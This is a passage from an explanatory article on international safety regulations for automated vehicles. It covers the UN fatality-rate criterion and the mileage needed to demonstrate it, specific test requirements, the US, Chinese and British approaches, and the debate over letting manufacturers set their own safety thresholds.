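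A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is one death in 10 million hours. At an average of 40 km/h, a fleet covers 400 million kilometres in that time, or about 249 million miles, so the criterion allows 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. That is a little over a third of the American rate for 2025. The criterion allows more deaths per mile at lower speeds, with a limit of 0.8 per 100 million miles for a shuttle averaging 20 km/h and 0.2 for a coach averaging 80 km/h.

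To show with 95% confidence that it meets the criterion, a fleet would have to drive for 3.00 / 10⁻⁷ hours, or 30 million hours, without a death. At 40 km/h this is about 750 million miles, nearly three times as far as Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

The EU generally limits each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 new registrations a year. A manufacturer that registered 1,500 vehicles at the start of each year and ran each one for ten hours a day would need almost three years to cover that distance, even if nobody died. So although the criterion is meant for market introduction, a manufacturer can only predict at that point that it will meet it.

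The regulation sets firmer numbers for particular situations. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist doing so at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person at first, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

The regulation also sets numerical criteria for when a car may turn across oncoming traffic. Drivers with priority should not have to slow down, but in dense traffic the car may make them do so if they have enough time. The regulation assumes that they react in 1.5 seconds and then brake at no more than 3 m/s². On these assumptions, an oncoming driver at 50 km/h would need 53 metres to stop. Manufacturers may use other values, but they have to document their own metrics and assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service.

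Some requirements settle questions of value that crash rates can't. If a risk to somebody's life is unavoidable, the software may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. It also may not put the lives of people outside the vehicle second to those of its passengers. A manufacturer could break this second rule even if its software reduced deaths overall, so the rule partly answers Koopman's objection about shifting risk onto pedestrians.

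The March 2026 amendment added stricter requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The car must avoid all collisions with people and obstacles in its path while driving in a car park at no more than 30 km/h. This narrow operational design domain makes such a strict requirement much more practical. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria, and the tests include a "smallest relevant object" placed behind bends and on ramps.

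The manufacturer specifies the test object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Read literally, this definition could let a system that cannot detect a toddler pass the tests with a larger dummy. The ban on collisions would still apply, but the authority could demand additional tests only if it noticed the problem.

### Standards in the United States, China and Britain

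American law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need to know whether they comply. The brake standard, with its 70-metre stopping distance and six test stops, easily meets this condition. The Alliance argues that much of the UN text does not, because "competent and careful" has no agreed measure and the requirement to follow traffic rules refers to state and local laws that often call for judgement. It still supported adopting the UN regulation, and it wants NHTSA to work with industry on objective metrics for particular scenarios.

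The demand for objectivity has so far left the United States without a federal standard for how an automated car should drive. In *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA asked for comments on developing a framework to define and assess the safety of such driving objectively. By 2026 it was working on voluntary guidance to replace a 2017 document, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. Possible chapters include safety cases, work zones, remote assistance and emergency responders, and the public has until 31 July 2027 to comment.

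Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations. For now, NHTSA mostly acts after cars have shown a defect, as it did with Waymo and the school buses.

China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. Chinese manufacturers may therefore have less freedom to interpret the general requirements themselves.

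Britain has put a standard close to the UN's into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles with two aims. Automated cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they should make the country's roads safer overall. These aims can lead to different decisions. A car that is safer than the average driver, but not as safe as a careful one, could reduce crashes and still fall short of the first aim. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain.

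### Letting manufacturers set the threshold

Vague wording can leave manufacturers free to choose their own thresholds. Suppose drivers in a city average three injury crashes per million miles, while those who are sober, rested and attentive average 1.5. A self-driving fleet with two would be safer than the first group but more dangerous than the second. "Competent and careful" suggests the second group, but the police rarely record whether a driver was tired or distracted, so a manufacturer has to estimate that group's crash rate, and the fleet would pass if the estimate were above two.

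An approval authority can reject the estimate, but countries recognise each other's approvals under Regulation 185, so a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be most lenient and then sell the cars in other countries. UN experts have set up workshops to compare how authorities apply the rules. These should reduce the differences but cannot replace a common threshold.

The public may also never learn which threshold a manufacturer chose. In Europe, manufacturers must include their acceptance criteria in the application for approval, so at least the authority sees them. The Alliance wants the UN rules to give confidential business information more protection. Companies have good reasons to keep source code secret, but much weaker reasons to hide how many deaths they consider acceptable.

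Supporters of the UN rules say that leaving out a threshold allows for different designs. At the June meeting, car makers' and suppliers' associations argued that safety cases ensure a high level of safety while leaving room for innovation. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, welcomed that the rules do not favour any technology or use (University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026)). A fixed threshold could also lead companies to add easy miles just to meet it.

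General wording also covers behaviour that nobody has listed. A careful driver does not pass a stopped school bus, so if a car does, an authority could object without waiting for an injury or a new clause. This is a stronger argument for general wording than flexibility, but it depends on authorities that are willing to make such judgements and have the expertise to defend them against a manufacturer that knows the software far better.

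A reasonable compromise would be to let manufacturers choose their own thresholds but require them to publish those thresholds before launch, along with the indicators that would show they were wrong. Outsiders could then compare companies, and a manufacturer could not relax a threshold after a month of poor results without anyone noticing.

The rules will change. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, describes them as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for the next phase's final draft amendments.

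One of the first topics may be driving software trained end to end. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN experts to consider whether these systems need their own requirements, since it is hard to tell how they reach a decision or what caused an accident. A manufacturer of such a system might have no separate stop-arm detector to test, so it would have to support the claim about school buses by testing the whole car.
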